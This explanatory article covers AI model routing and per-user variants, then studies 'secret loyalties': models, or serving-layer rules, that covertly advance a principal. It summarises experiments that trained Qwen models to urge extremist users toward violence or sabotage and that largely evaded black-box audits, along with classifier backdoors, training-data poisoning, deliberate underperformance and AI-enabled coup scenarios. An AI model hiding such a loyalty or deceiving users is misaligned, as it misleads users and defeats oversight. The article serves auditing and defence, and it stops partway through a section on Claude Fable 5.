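# Model routers and per-user model variants in AI products

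## How a request reaches one model among several

A model router is software that picks which of several AI models will answer a request to an AI product. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had one in some form since August 2025, and cloud companies sell routers to developers who build their own products. Companies use routers mainly to save money, since large models cost more to run and small ones can handle a good share of requests. A router can also use what the company knows about the person asking, so two people who type the same words into the same product may get answers from different models. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but the same software could give chosen people a model that behaves differently, or that serves someone else's interests, without anyone telling them. To find out whether everyone gets the same model, an outsider first needs to know how requests are routed.

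### Models, configurations and variants

A *model* is a trained neural network, defined by its *weights*, which are the numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. A network with different weights is a different model, even if the company keeps the old name.

When companies serve a model, they add a *configuration*, which is everything applied on top of the weights to handle a request. The best-known part is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company puts before the user's message and usually hides from the user. A configuration can also include adapters (small sets of added weights that change the model's behaviour without altering the original weights), steering (shifting the network's internal signals in some direction while it runs), sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each word is) and filters on inputs or outputs. A model with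 a particular configuration is a *variant*.

Users can notice a configuration change even when a model's weights stay the same. The 22 January 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant under a heading that describes a system prompt update. System prompts are easy to modify but change a model's output less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card also reports that after an update made GPT-4o flatter users in spring 2025, OpenAI both returned to an earlier version of the model and adjusted the prompt.

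A configuration can also change by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. The change also unintentionally shortened the time at the Extended setting, which OpenAI corrected on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had picked Extended got a variant that thought for less time under the same label.

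### The path of one request

Suppose a woman in Lyon, signed in on a paid plan, asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. Her message goes first to the *serving layer*, the software that receives a request, picks a model variant and returns the answer. Companies publish only some details of how their serving layers work, and the order of the stages differs between products, but a typical path has eight.

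The serving layer looks up her account and finds her plan, her country, her settings and perhaps an estimate of her age. It also checks whether she is in the test group of any running experiment. Next, a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as risky, checks the message. A question about two common medicines would probably pass, but one about the lethal dose might not. In ChatGPT, signs of acute distress have been enough to move a conversation to another model. Then the *router*, another part of the serving layer, chooses which variant answers.

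The serving layer now puts together the text that the model will read: the system prompt, any saved facts about the user, the earlier conversation and her question. OpenAI trains its models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The model writes its answer, and an output filter may check it and stop or hold it. OpenAI is fairly open about having such checks, but not about how they work. Its newer model GPT-6 Astra, for example, has extra monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation when it detects that an agent may have misread its instructions.

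Finally, the interface shows the user a model name. The serving layer supplies this name, and nothing in the model's weights guarantees that it is correct. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked. Some models never appear in the menu, including the small ones that take over when a user reaches their usage limit.

Five of the eight stages happen before the model generates any text, and each of the five can make this woman's answer differ from her neighbour's. They do this through a *routing rule*, a condition on the request or the account that sends the request to a given variant. A rule can use any information available to the serving layer. The usual signals are listed below, with examples from the two OpenAI documents above and from OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026.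 Some examples concern features or safeguards, since a rule can switch those as easily as models.

| Signal | Where it comes from | Example in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The text of the conversation | The GPT-5 router of 2025 read the type of conversation |
| Difficulty | A prediction from the text, or a phrase such as "think hard about this" | The same router read both |
| Account | Settings and workspace membership | Administrators of business workspaces can control which models members may use |
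| Plan | Billing records | Free and Go, the cheapest paid tier, got GPT-5.6 Luna; eligible higher plans got GPT-6 Sol |
| Country | Network address, phone number or billing details | A feature that reads health records opened in July 2026 to users in the United States only |
| Estimated age | A model's guess from the age of the account, hours of activity, usage patterns and stated age | Accounts that look under 18 get extra safeguards |
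| Load | How much the user has already asked for, and how much hardware is free | A different model may step in after a usage limit |
| Suspected risk | The safety classifier | Some biology and cybersecurity requests meet a refusal or further checks |

### Trading quality against cost

For an everyday question, the router's job is to weigh how good each model's answer is likely to be against what it will cost. For a request *x* the rule is to choose the model *m* with the highest score:

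$$m^* = \arg\max_m \,[\,q(m,x) - \lambda \cdot c(m,x)\,]$$

Here *q* is the predicted quality of that model's answer, *c* is its predicted cost, and λ (lambda) is a number that the operator sets. At λ = 0, cost has no effect and the router picks the model with the highest predicted quality. A higher λ means the operator will give up more quality to save a unit of cost.

In an invented example, a small model costs 1 unit per answer and a large one costs 10. One user asks for the date of a battle, and another asks for the error in a long proof.

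| Request (all figures invented) | Model | Quality | Cost | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a battle | Small | 0.97 | 1 | **0.95** | **0.92** |
| Date of a battle | Large | 0.98 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Error in a proof | Small | 0.45 | 1 | 0.43 | **0.40** |
| Error in a proof | Large | 0.85 | 10 | **0.65** | 0.35 |

The question about the battle goes to the small model at both settings. The request for a proof goes to the large model at λ = 0.02 and to the small one at λ = 0.05, with the switch at 0.40 ÷ 9, or about 0.044. The question, the user and both models' weights are the same at both settings. An operator could raise λ at busy hours or set it higher for free accounts, and users would see only worse answers to hard questions.

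Published routers use the same rule in slightly different forms. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, score each model as (1 − λ) times quality minus λ times cost, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by (1 − λ) gives the rule above, with λ/(1 − λ) in place of λ. They also point out that the rule maximizes quality for a fixed budget, and that each value of λ corresponds to a different budget. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA, in *LLM Router*, weight quality by λ instead, so a high λ makes the router more expensive, the opposite of its effect in *MultiTurnRoute*.

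The harder part is estimating *q* and *c* before any model has answered. Varshney and colleagues feed the question to an openly available model, record its internal activity before it writes anything, and train a small network to predict from that activity how likely each candidate model is to answer correctly. To estimate cost, they count the tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill) in the question and assume each candidate's answer will be its median length.

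Their data also show why routing is useful. They put 14,469 test questions to nine models, from large commercial ones to small open ones. All nine were right on 52.5% of the questions and all nine were wrong on 12.8%, so for nearly two thirds of the set the choice of model affected only the cost. At its best, their router cost 74% less than sending every question to the most expensive model, and it closed 46% of the accuracy gap between the best single model and a perfect router. These were exam and programming questions, which have right answers. A request for advice about a quarrel with a sister has no such answer, so for requests like that *q* can only be a guess at what people will like.

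In a long conversation, switching to a model with a lower list price can cost more than staying, because the current model can reuse cached results from processing the earlier turns. Xue and colleagues cite prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet of $3.00 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. After 20,000 tokens of conversation, rereading the history would cost $0.006 with Sonnet and $0.02 with a hypothetical model priced at $1 per million. A router that takes this into account will tend to stay with the current model, so the same question can go to one model at the start of a chat and to another forty messages in.

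Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and OpenRouter, which give developers access to models from several companies, each offer a ready-made router. Amazon's chooses between models in one family, while OpenRouter's, called Auto, chooses among models from many companies. Developers who call one of these services' routers at least know that a router is choosing the model.

### How an experiment picks its users

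Companies also compare variants by routing different users to each one. In an A/B test, the simplest form, one group of users gets version A, another gets version B, and the company measures the difference. The assignment has to be random across users but stable for each user, because someone whose model changed personality from one day to the next would be confused and would distort the measurement.

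The standard method in the software industry is hashing. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The serving layer hashes the account number together with the name of the experiment, say "20417" and "shorter-answers", and keeps the last two digits of the result. If the rule sends 00 to 04 to the new variant and everything else to the old one, about 5% of accounts get the new variant. If account 20417 gets 37, it gets 37 on every visit and every device, without a stored list. Including the experiment's name changes the assignments for each experiment, so the same 5% of people do not end up in every test. To widen the test to 20%, the company changes 04 to 19, and everyone who already had the new variant keeps it.

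When a product assigns variants by account number, a tester who repeats a question on one account will never see the other variant. Two otherwise identical accounts can differ for weeks solely because of their account numbers, so a difference between accounts is weak evidence that someone has singled one of them out. Each new account gets a new draw. In an experiment that includes 5% of accounts, ten new accounts have a 40% chance of including at least one in the test group (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 accounts.

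The assignment step can also check the account against a list, with a condition such as "If the account number is one of these forty, use variant C." Creating new accounts will never trigger that condition.

OpenAI runs A/B tests on ordinary ChatGPT users. It reported in August 2025 that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter, had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users in early A/B tests of GPT-5's fast model against GPT-4o. Since it published these figures on launch day, some users must have been getting answers from the new model before its announcement. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it also sets its reasoning models' thinking times based on ongoing experiments. Users in the early group occasionally notice a change. OpenAI tested a merger of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes on a small group of Pro subscribers ahead of a general change in December 2026, and the title of TechRadar's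 *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes one of them.

### The GPT-5 router of August 2025

The best-documented router in a consumer product is the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered several models. The fast one, which OpenAI labelled gpt-5-main, answered most questions. The slower one, gpt-5-thinking, is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. The router chose between them in real time based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needed tools such as web search, and the user's explicit intent, so typing "think hard about this" could affect the choice. Once a user had reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. This is a *fallback*, in which another, usually less capable, model answers after a limit,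 a classifier or a fault has ruled out the first.

OpenAI trained the router continuously on how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Manual switches make sense as corrections, since a user who gets a quick answer and then picks the thinking model is signaling that the router chose badly. Continuous training also means that *q* in the formula keeps changing, so the same question from the same account could go to a different model a month later. OpenAI did not list cost among the router's inputs, but cost very likely influenced a design that kept the expensive model for a minority of questions.

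Developers had direct access to the thinking model and its two smaller versions through OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests. Each model has its own *endpoint*, an address to which a program sends requests for that model. So a developer who tested "GPT-5" that autumn was mostly testing a model that a ChatGPT user asking the same thing would usually not have reached.

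When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and users who had grown attached to them protested. Others complained that they had no control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to pass off weaker models on them (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, *Fortune*). OpenAI said that it had fixed faults in the routing and raised the usage limits. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had already called the old menu a "very confusing mess", but within days of the launch ChatGPT had a menu again. It offered Auto, Fast and Thinking for GPT-5, and GPT-4o for all paying users, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*.

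Two of the specialists Goldman interviewed show how little outsiders could establish about OpenAI's routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined their replies. That would explain small contradictions within an answer, but he could not confirm it. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, said nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4 had also used a router.

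### Automatic selection since then

GPT-5.1, released on 12 November 2025, kept the router under the name GPT-5.1 Auto. The fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, could now do some light reasoning on harder questions, so part of the decision about when to reason moved from the router to the model.

A month later most users lost the router. *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn it from free and Go accounts, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* put at hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's entry for 11 December 2025 confirms the withdrawal. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and would have to select Thinking themselves, so anyone who did not know to ask for reasoning no longer got it. OpenAI said the change was meant to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes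 it to saving money, and the two explanations are compatible.

On 17 March 2026 OpenAI made routing an optional setting for paying users. It cut the menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro and moved the old Auto function under a "Configure" button, as "Auto-switch to Thinking". TechRadar described the switch as on by default, whereas OpenAI wrote that it would be on for those whose last chat had used Auto. OpenAI's account is the better guide, but a tester should check the setting on each account. On 10 June the menu changed to levels of effort (Instant, Medium, High and, for Pro subscribers, more), with an option to let Instant move up to Medium automatically.

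By late October 2026, little of the original router remained in ordinary chats. On the Plus and Pro plans, the automatic step-up, now called "Higher intelligence", was no longer available on the web, and OpenAI told users to choose the level themselves. Business accounts still had it. Free and Go accounts got GPT-5.6 Luna for everything, including harder questions sent with the Think button.

ChatGPT still switches models silently in other cases. Users who had chosen "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. When a user reaches a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. Users on the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance are moved automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. That fallback will also have to change. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement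 date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and that GPT-6.2 Sol is already reaching paid accounts in its place.

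## What to look for: a variant that serves someone else's interests

Most differences between two people's answers are innocent. One person may be on a cheaper plan, or in a 5% test of a new personality. An auditor is trying to rule out a rarer and more serious case, in which some people get a variant that serves someone else's interests. Suppose a tax inspector asks a chatbot whether a firm's books look suspicious, and her account gets a variant that plays down doubts about that firm. The reply would be fluent, mostly accurate and shown under the usual model name, so she would have no particular reason to distrust it.

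### Secret loyalties and principals

A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the *principal*. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the means. In the inspector's case, it is the firm.

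Their online summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which makes their own example from a commercial product doubtful. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins. If so, the model favoured Musk's opinions without anyone having arranged it, and an outsider who saw only the answers could not have told whether the behaviour was deliberate. The behaviour also depended on the question, so comparing two accounts would probably not have exposed it.

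Loyalties can be narrow or broad, both in when they activate and in what the model then does. A loyalty may activate only on a single password, or whenever the model finds a chance to help its principal. The model may then do anything from producing one fixed output to taking whatever action it judges most useful. Some researchers use the term "loyalty" only for the broad end. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, excludes models that merely drop their safeguards on reading a password.

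Definitions also differ on who the loyalty must be hidden from. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) includes the developer, which would seem to exclude a loyalty that the company as a whole had chosen. The wider definition, which covers such a loyalty, is more useful to an outside inspector because the inspector is equally misled in both cases.

### Secret loyalties as a route to power

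The worry about secret loyalties comes largely from research on coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and employees can go to the press. If AI systems take over those jobs and obey one leader, that check on the leader disappears. Legislators, journalists and rival officials could see and oppose an open loyalty of this kind, but they would have nothing obvious to object to if the AI systems appeared to serve the institution.

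Davidson and colleagues think that secretly loyal AI systems could do more damage than a human spy because they can be copied and can help build their successors. A whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. A secretly loyal system that works on the next generation of AI could pass its loyalty on, and that generation could do the same, until an army is using equipment that passed its security tests but is secretly loyal to someone else. Such a system could also do its best work for its principal, the person or group it secretly serves, while deliberately underperforming for everyone else, or it could give the principal's opponents bad advice. Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely principal.

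Their scenarios require AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and governments and armies that rely on it. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to secretly plant a loyalty in a prominent model because it took a lot of technical work. They expected this to become easier once AI systems did most of the work of building AI.

That shift is under way. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. The paper also reports that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers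 had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The argument depends most on whether detection keeps up. Davidson and colleagues concede that it might, since testers can run a system on enormous numbers of inputs, and planting a loyalty may leave traces in the training data. The argument also depends on an army relying on one supplier, so they recommend buying military AI from several. But the tax inspector's case requires only a model that can slant an answer and a way to choose who gets the slanted one, not a coup or superhuman AI.

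### A loyalty outside the weights

Most writers on secret loyalties assume that the loyalty is in the model's weights. Every copy of the model then has it, including the one evaluators test, so to avoid detection it has to stay dormant until something in the conversation triggers it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding assistant that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software.

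A company can submit a model that passes evaluation because nothing is wrong with it. A routing rule in the serving layer then sends a few accounts to another variant, which may have different weights or only a different system prompt, while the evaluated model still answers nearly everyone. A fact about the account, stored in the company's software, triggers the behaviour, so even a perfect examination of the evaluated weights would not reveal the trigger.

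This arrangement also requires less capability from the model. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but if the router picks the targets, the model does not have to recognise them or decide when to act.

Davidson and colleagues recommend hashing a model's weights straight after training and storing the resulting fingerprint in several safe places. Anyone with access to the weights can later recompute the fingerprint to check for changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar checks against what they call a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned set. A matching fingerprint proves that the stored file is intact, but not that this file produced a particular answer. It also does not cover the system prompt or the rest of the configuration.

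The safety classifiers in the serving layer are also vulnerable. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger) in a safety classifier. The classifier's performance dropped so little that adversarial testing could miss the backdoor.

Even so, Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for an attacker. An outsider can plant text on the public web and hope that a company collects it, and they cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker needs access to the company's systems to change a serving layer, and the change would normally leave a record that other employees could find. A loyalty in the serving layer also does not pass to successor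 models or to copies running elsewhere, so it would not produce the military scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe.

The serving layer lets someone who wants influence target it precisely. A rule can cover one ministry for one month and then disappear, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### Who could cause it, and what they would need

An employee acting alone would need permission to change routing rules or configurations, and would have to get the change past reviewers. The employee might be working for a foreign state, and a state could also break in from outside. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems and insiders as moderately likely, partly because insiders risk prosecution. They know of no case that has tested American computer-crime law on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

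According to Banerjee and Aarne, executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They still need staff who will carry out the instruction and keep quiet about it, but they will need fewer of them as AI agents do more of the engineering. One of Banerjee and Aarne's precedents is Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests. That case resembles a loyalty in the serving layer quite closely, because the cars performed one way in the test and another on the road.

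To get a company to serve such a variant, a government would need legal power over the company or enough informal pressure, and probably a way to forbid disclosure. The company's own engineers would then make the change by the normal procedure, perhaps believing it was lawful. Even if they were right, the user would still be getting advice from a variant that serves someone else's interests.

A reseller, meaning a company that sells access to other companies' models through its own service, can provide an altered model without the developer's involvement. It runs its own serving layer, so it can add instructions or answer with a different model under the advertised name. The developer's weights, fingerprints and evaluations would be unaffected, and customers who went to the developer directly would see nothing unusual. A reseller is more likely to do this to save money than to serve someone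 else's interests, but a customer would find either equally hard to detect.

### How hard a planted loyalty is to find

The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), in which Lamerton and Roger trained a secret loyalty into openly available models and then tried to find it. They used Qwen-2.5-Instruct models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty was to a real politician, whom they do not name. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, for example through violence or sabotage. In all other conversations, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

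The training worked about equally well at each size. On 200 new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty activated 70.0% of the time in the smallest and largest models and 69.5% in the middle one. Lamerton and Roger also measured selectivity, which is how often the model behaved normally when the condition was not met. It was between 97.5% and 98.5% when the conversation concerned the right politician but the user was not extreme, and 99% or 100% when the user was extreme but favoured someone else. In ordinary conversations, the trained models' word choices hardly differed from those of the originals. An AI judge did the scoring. It disagreed with the researchers' own labels in 5 of 50 conversations, and each time it had labelled a conversation as loyal when the researchers had not, so the true activation rate may be slightly below 70%.

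A 7B comparison model was trained without the counterexamples, in which the model refuses because it has the wrong kind of user or the wrong politician. It activated more often, at 77%, but its selectivity fell to 78% for the wrong kind of user and 81% for the wrong politician. Its mistakes were concentrated on politicians similar to the principal, so testing similar cases might reveal a carelessly trained loyalty.

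Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five static methods, whose prompts did not adapt to the model's replies. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, started its answer for it, started a supposedly private note for it to continue, removed the usual chat format and let it complete a sentence, or had it write both sides of a conversation. For each combination of model, method and level, they ran ten prompts three times each, producing 30 completions.

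| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result of any static method | Average over the five methods, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Also the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 17% (7B) | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| 5 | The condition and the principal | 33% (32B) | 4.7% to 16.7% |

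The table covers the three main models. Where it shows zero, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 2%, since there were 150 completions per model and level. The 17% is much less certain because it comes from 5 of 30 completions, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 34%.

The zero at level 3 may be the most surprising figure, because those auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. But describing such a user is different from imitating one, and they did not know which politician the user should support. The 70% activation rate came from conversations in which a simulated user expressed extreme views in favour of that politician. When the auditors knew his name, direct questions worked best on the 7B model. Of the five methods, this is also the only one an ordinary chatbot user could easily try.

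An automated auditor called Petri, which holds adaptive conversations with the model under test, did little better until it had full information. At level 5, manual checks found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of its 20 conversations with the three models. But an untrained 1.5B model with no loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. These were *false positives*, harmless cases wrongly flagged by a check, and they came from pushing a small model with extreme prompts.

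Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 static audit on the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. They detected a loyalty in 18% of 50 attempts for the real principal and in 4% to 8% for each of the others. So an auditor who already suspects someone can test the suspicion by comparing that person with others. An auditor without a suspect would need many more conversations. Checking 20 possible principals under 10 possible conditions, with 20 Petri conversations for each pair, would take 4,000 conversations for one model.

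Inspecting the training data worked far better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning each would be as training data. The instructions didn't mention a politician or a loyalty. When 12.5% of the mixture was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. A sample of 100 from the 12.5% mixture would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so most of them did not get the worst rating. But Lamerton and Roger point out that one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. The loyalty still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of cases after dilution.

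These results come from small models, a single scenario and 30 completions per cell, so differences of a few points between models or methods mean little. The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the prepared ones. Its training data were easy to spot because they openly encouraged violence, but Lamerton and Roger warn that newer techniques can carry a behaviour in training data that look innocuous. Commercial models are much larger, and a loyalty that led to slightly better reviews for one firm would be harder to score than one that encourages sabotage. The results are good evidence that questioning a model is a weak test, but weaker evidence about how often it would fail on a commercial product.

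### When the loyal variant is not the one tested

Lamerton and Roger's auditors always had the loyal model in front of them. A person testing a commercial product may not. Let *d* be the chance that one attempt exposes the loyalty when it reaches the loyal variant, and let *f* be the *routing fraction*, the share of an endpoint's requests that a variant other than the advertised one answers. If that other variant is the loyal one and the router picks requests at random, the chance of finding it in *n* attempts is

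$$P = 1 - (1 - f \cdot d)^n$$

If *d* is one in six, the best rate at level 4, and every request goes to the loyal variant, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of success. If only 5% of requests go to that variant, the same chance takes about 360 attempts. If the router works from a list of accounts, *f* is zero for a tester who is not on it. Her audit will find nothing, even at level 5, and that result will be correct for the variant she reached.

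Inspecting training data has the same weakness. The evaluated model's data would be clean, because the poisoned data were used to train a different model or adapter, and a loyalty added through a system prompt needs no training data. So the method that worked best in the experiment can't reveal a loyalty in the serving layer unless the auditor can also establish which variant answered which user.

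But a tester who reaches such a variant may have better chances than one in six. A loyalty trained into a public model has to stay dormant almost all the time, while a variant that only chosen people reach can favour its principal in every relevant answer, so an ordinary question might expose it. Comparing answers from different accounts is therefore more promising than questioning one account at length, as long as one of the accounts receives the variant and the provider does not recognise the test.

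### Four questions for sorting cases

An auditor who finds that two people got different variants can classify the case by asking whether the company disclosed the rule, whether the user learned of it at the time, whose interest the difference serves, and whether anyone outside the company can check. Three invented cases illustrate this.

In the evening, a chatbot company sends questions from free accounts to a smaller model. Its terms of use mention that it "may use different models", but the name on the screen stays the same.

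A novelist asks another chatbot how a character might make a nerve agent. A safety classifier flags the question, a less capable model gives a general answer, and a notice explains the switch and links to the published policy.

The owner of a third company has a stake in a copper mine. A routing rule gives forty officials at the environment ministry a variant whose system prompt tells it to play down the mine's effect on drinking water.

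| Question | Cost saving | Safety fallback | Covert loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company disclose the rule? | Vaguely, in its terms | Yes | No |
| Did the user learn of it at the time? | No | Yes | No |
| Whose interest does the difference serve? | The company's, through lower costs | Possible victims of misuse | The owner's, through the officials' decisions |
| Can anyone outside check? | Mostly, by comparing plans and hours | Yes, by asking the same question | Only from an official's account, or with the company's records |

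Nearly every routing rule benefits the company somehow, so it helps to ask whether the benefit depends on the user believing the answer. The company in the first case saves the same amount whether or not the free user trusts the reply. The mine's owner gains only if the officials believe what they read and act on it. By this test, the first case is not a loyalty, though it is poor disclosure and perhaps a breach of consumer law if paying customers are affected.

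Some cases fall in between. If a company tells users that its assistant recommends the company's own products, the assistant's loyalty is open, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such loyalties. A safety fallback serves the same people whether or not the user is notified, but without a notice the user cannot tell it from a fault or something worse. The hidden safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raise the same difficulty.

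To a user, the officials' variant and the smaller model used to save money in the evening may look alike at first, because in both cases the answer seems thin and the model name has not changed. Asking about other mines would help tell them apart. A smaller model should be about equally vague on the water near five different mines, while the officials' variant would be reassuring about only one. Lamerton and Roger used the same idea when they compared five politicians. The questions would have to come from an account that the rule covers, so a researcher would need one of the forty officials to ask them.

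## Routing by topic in ChatGPT and Claude

Outsiders can study topic-based routing more easily than account-based routing, because anyone can type the words that trigger it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use topic-based rules for requests that look sensitive. Users learned how widely OpenAI's rule applied by reading the technical records of their own chats. Anthropic described its most disputed rule in its own documentation, and readers noticed the paragraph within hours of the release.

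### ChatGPT's safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that ChatGPT would switch conversations to another model in moments of "acute distress". The company was facing lawsuits in the United States over a teenager's suicide. According to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, ChatGPT had allegedly offered help with a suicide note, among other things.

Around 27 September, users found that the rule went further. A technical record behind each ChatGPT reply names the model that wrote it, and some records named "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI's documentation did not mention. The Decoder reported that users had also found "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to take over when a request might involve something illegal.

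Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September and acknowledged the strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses. Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a weblog, reproduced his statement. Turley said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that might switch to a reasoning model, or to a GPT-5 model designed for such contexts, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He compared this to how ChatGPT already sent hard questions to a reasoning model, and said the goal was for answers to follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

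Sensitive and emotional topics cover far more than acute distress. A user who mentions a divorce or warmly thanks the chatbot may be emotional without being in danger. According to heise, nobody outside OpenAI knew how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

Telling users about a switch only when they ask also has limited value, because they have to suspect one first. Routing works message by message, so a user's question might go to her usual model. The reply could then correctly name that model even though the safety model had written the previous answer. Turley gave no reason for leaving out a visible notice.

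*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) gives the most detailed outside evidence. Lex collected 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, many of them addressed to a persona called Nexus, and checked which had gone to gpt-5-chat-safety. The records also contained a field showing that an "autoswitcher" was enabled. One rerouted message was "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus," and another asked how Nexus's view differed from the language model's, though neither shows any sign of distress.

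Lex also compared two nearly identical requests. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the model Lex had selected, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. This is suggestive, but it is only one pair. The second request adds praise and a name, and the two came at different points in the conversation. If the classifier also reads earlier messages, those could have caused the difference in routing. Sending each version twenty times in fresh chats would have been a much better test.

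The records are good evidence that harmless messages reached a model the user had not chosen. They are weaker evidence for Lex's larger conclusion that any emotional or persona-based prompt triggers the router, because they cover one person's unusual style of conversation. Lex's explanations for the switches are guesses, because only OpenAI can inspect the classifier.

The Decoder reported similar complaints from other users, who found the router patronizing and objected that OpenAI did not explain when or why it switched models. Some thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Lex argued that a company that silently replaces a customer's chosen model may be engaging in a deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law, and pointed out that Sam Altman had promised on 16 September to treat adult users like adults. The legal argument is plausible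 for a paying customer who picked GPT-4o by name, but Lex cites no court or regulator that has accepted it.

OpenAI had a reason to reroute messages broadly. People in danger often don't say so directly, so a classifier that flags only unmistakable emergencies will miss some of them. But people attached to GPT-4o were probably rerouted more than most, since they wrote it affectionate messages, and they were also likely to notice a change of tone.

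### Claude Fable 5 and its visible fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's safety document, the *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of them and was released only to vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software.

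The extra safeguards are classifiers that look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's output), and frontier LLM development (building the most capable large language models). Anthropic handled the first three topics openly from the start, but planned to hide the safeguard on LLM development.

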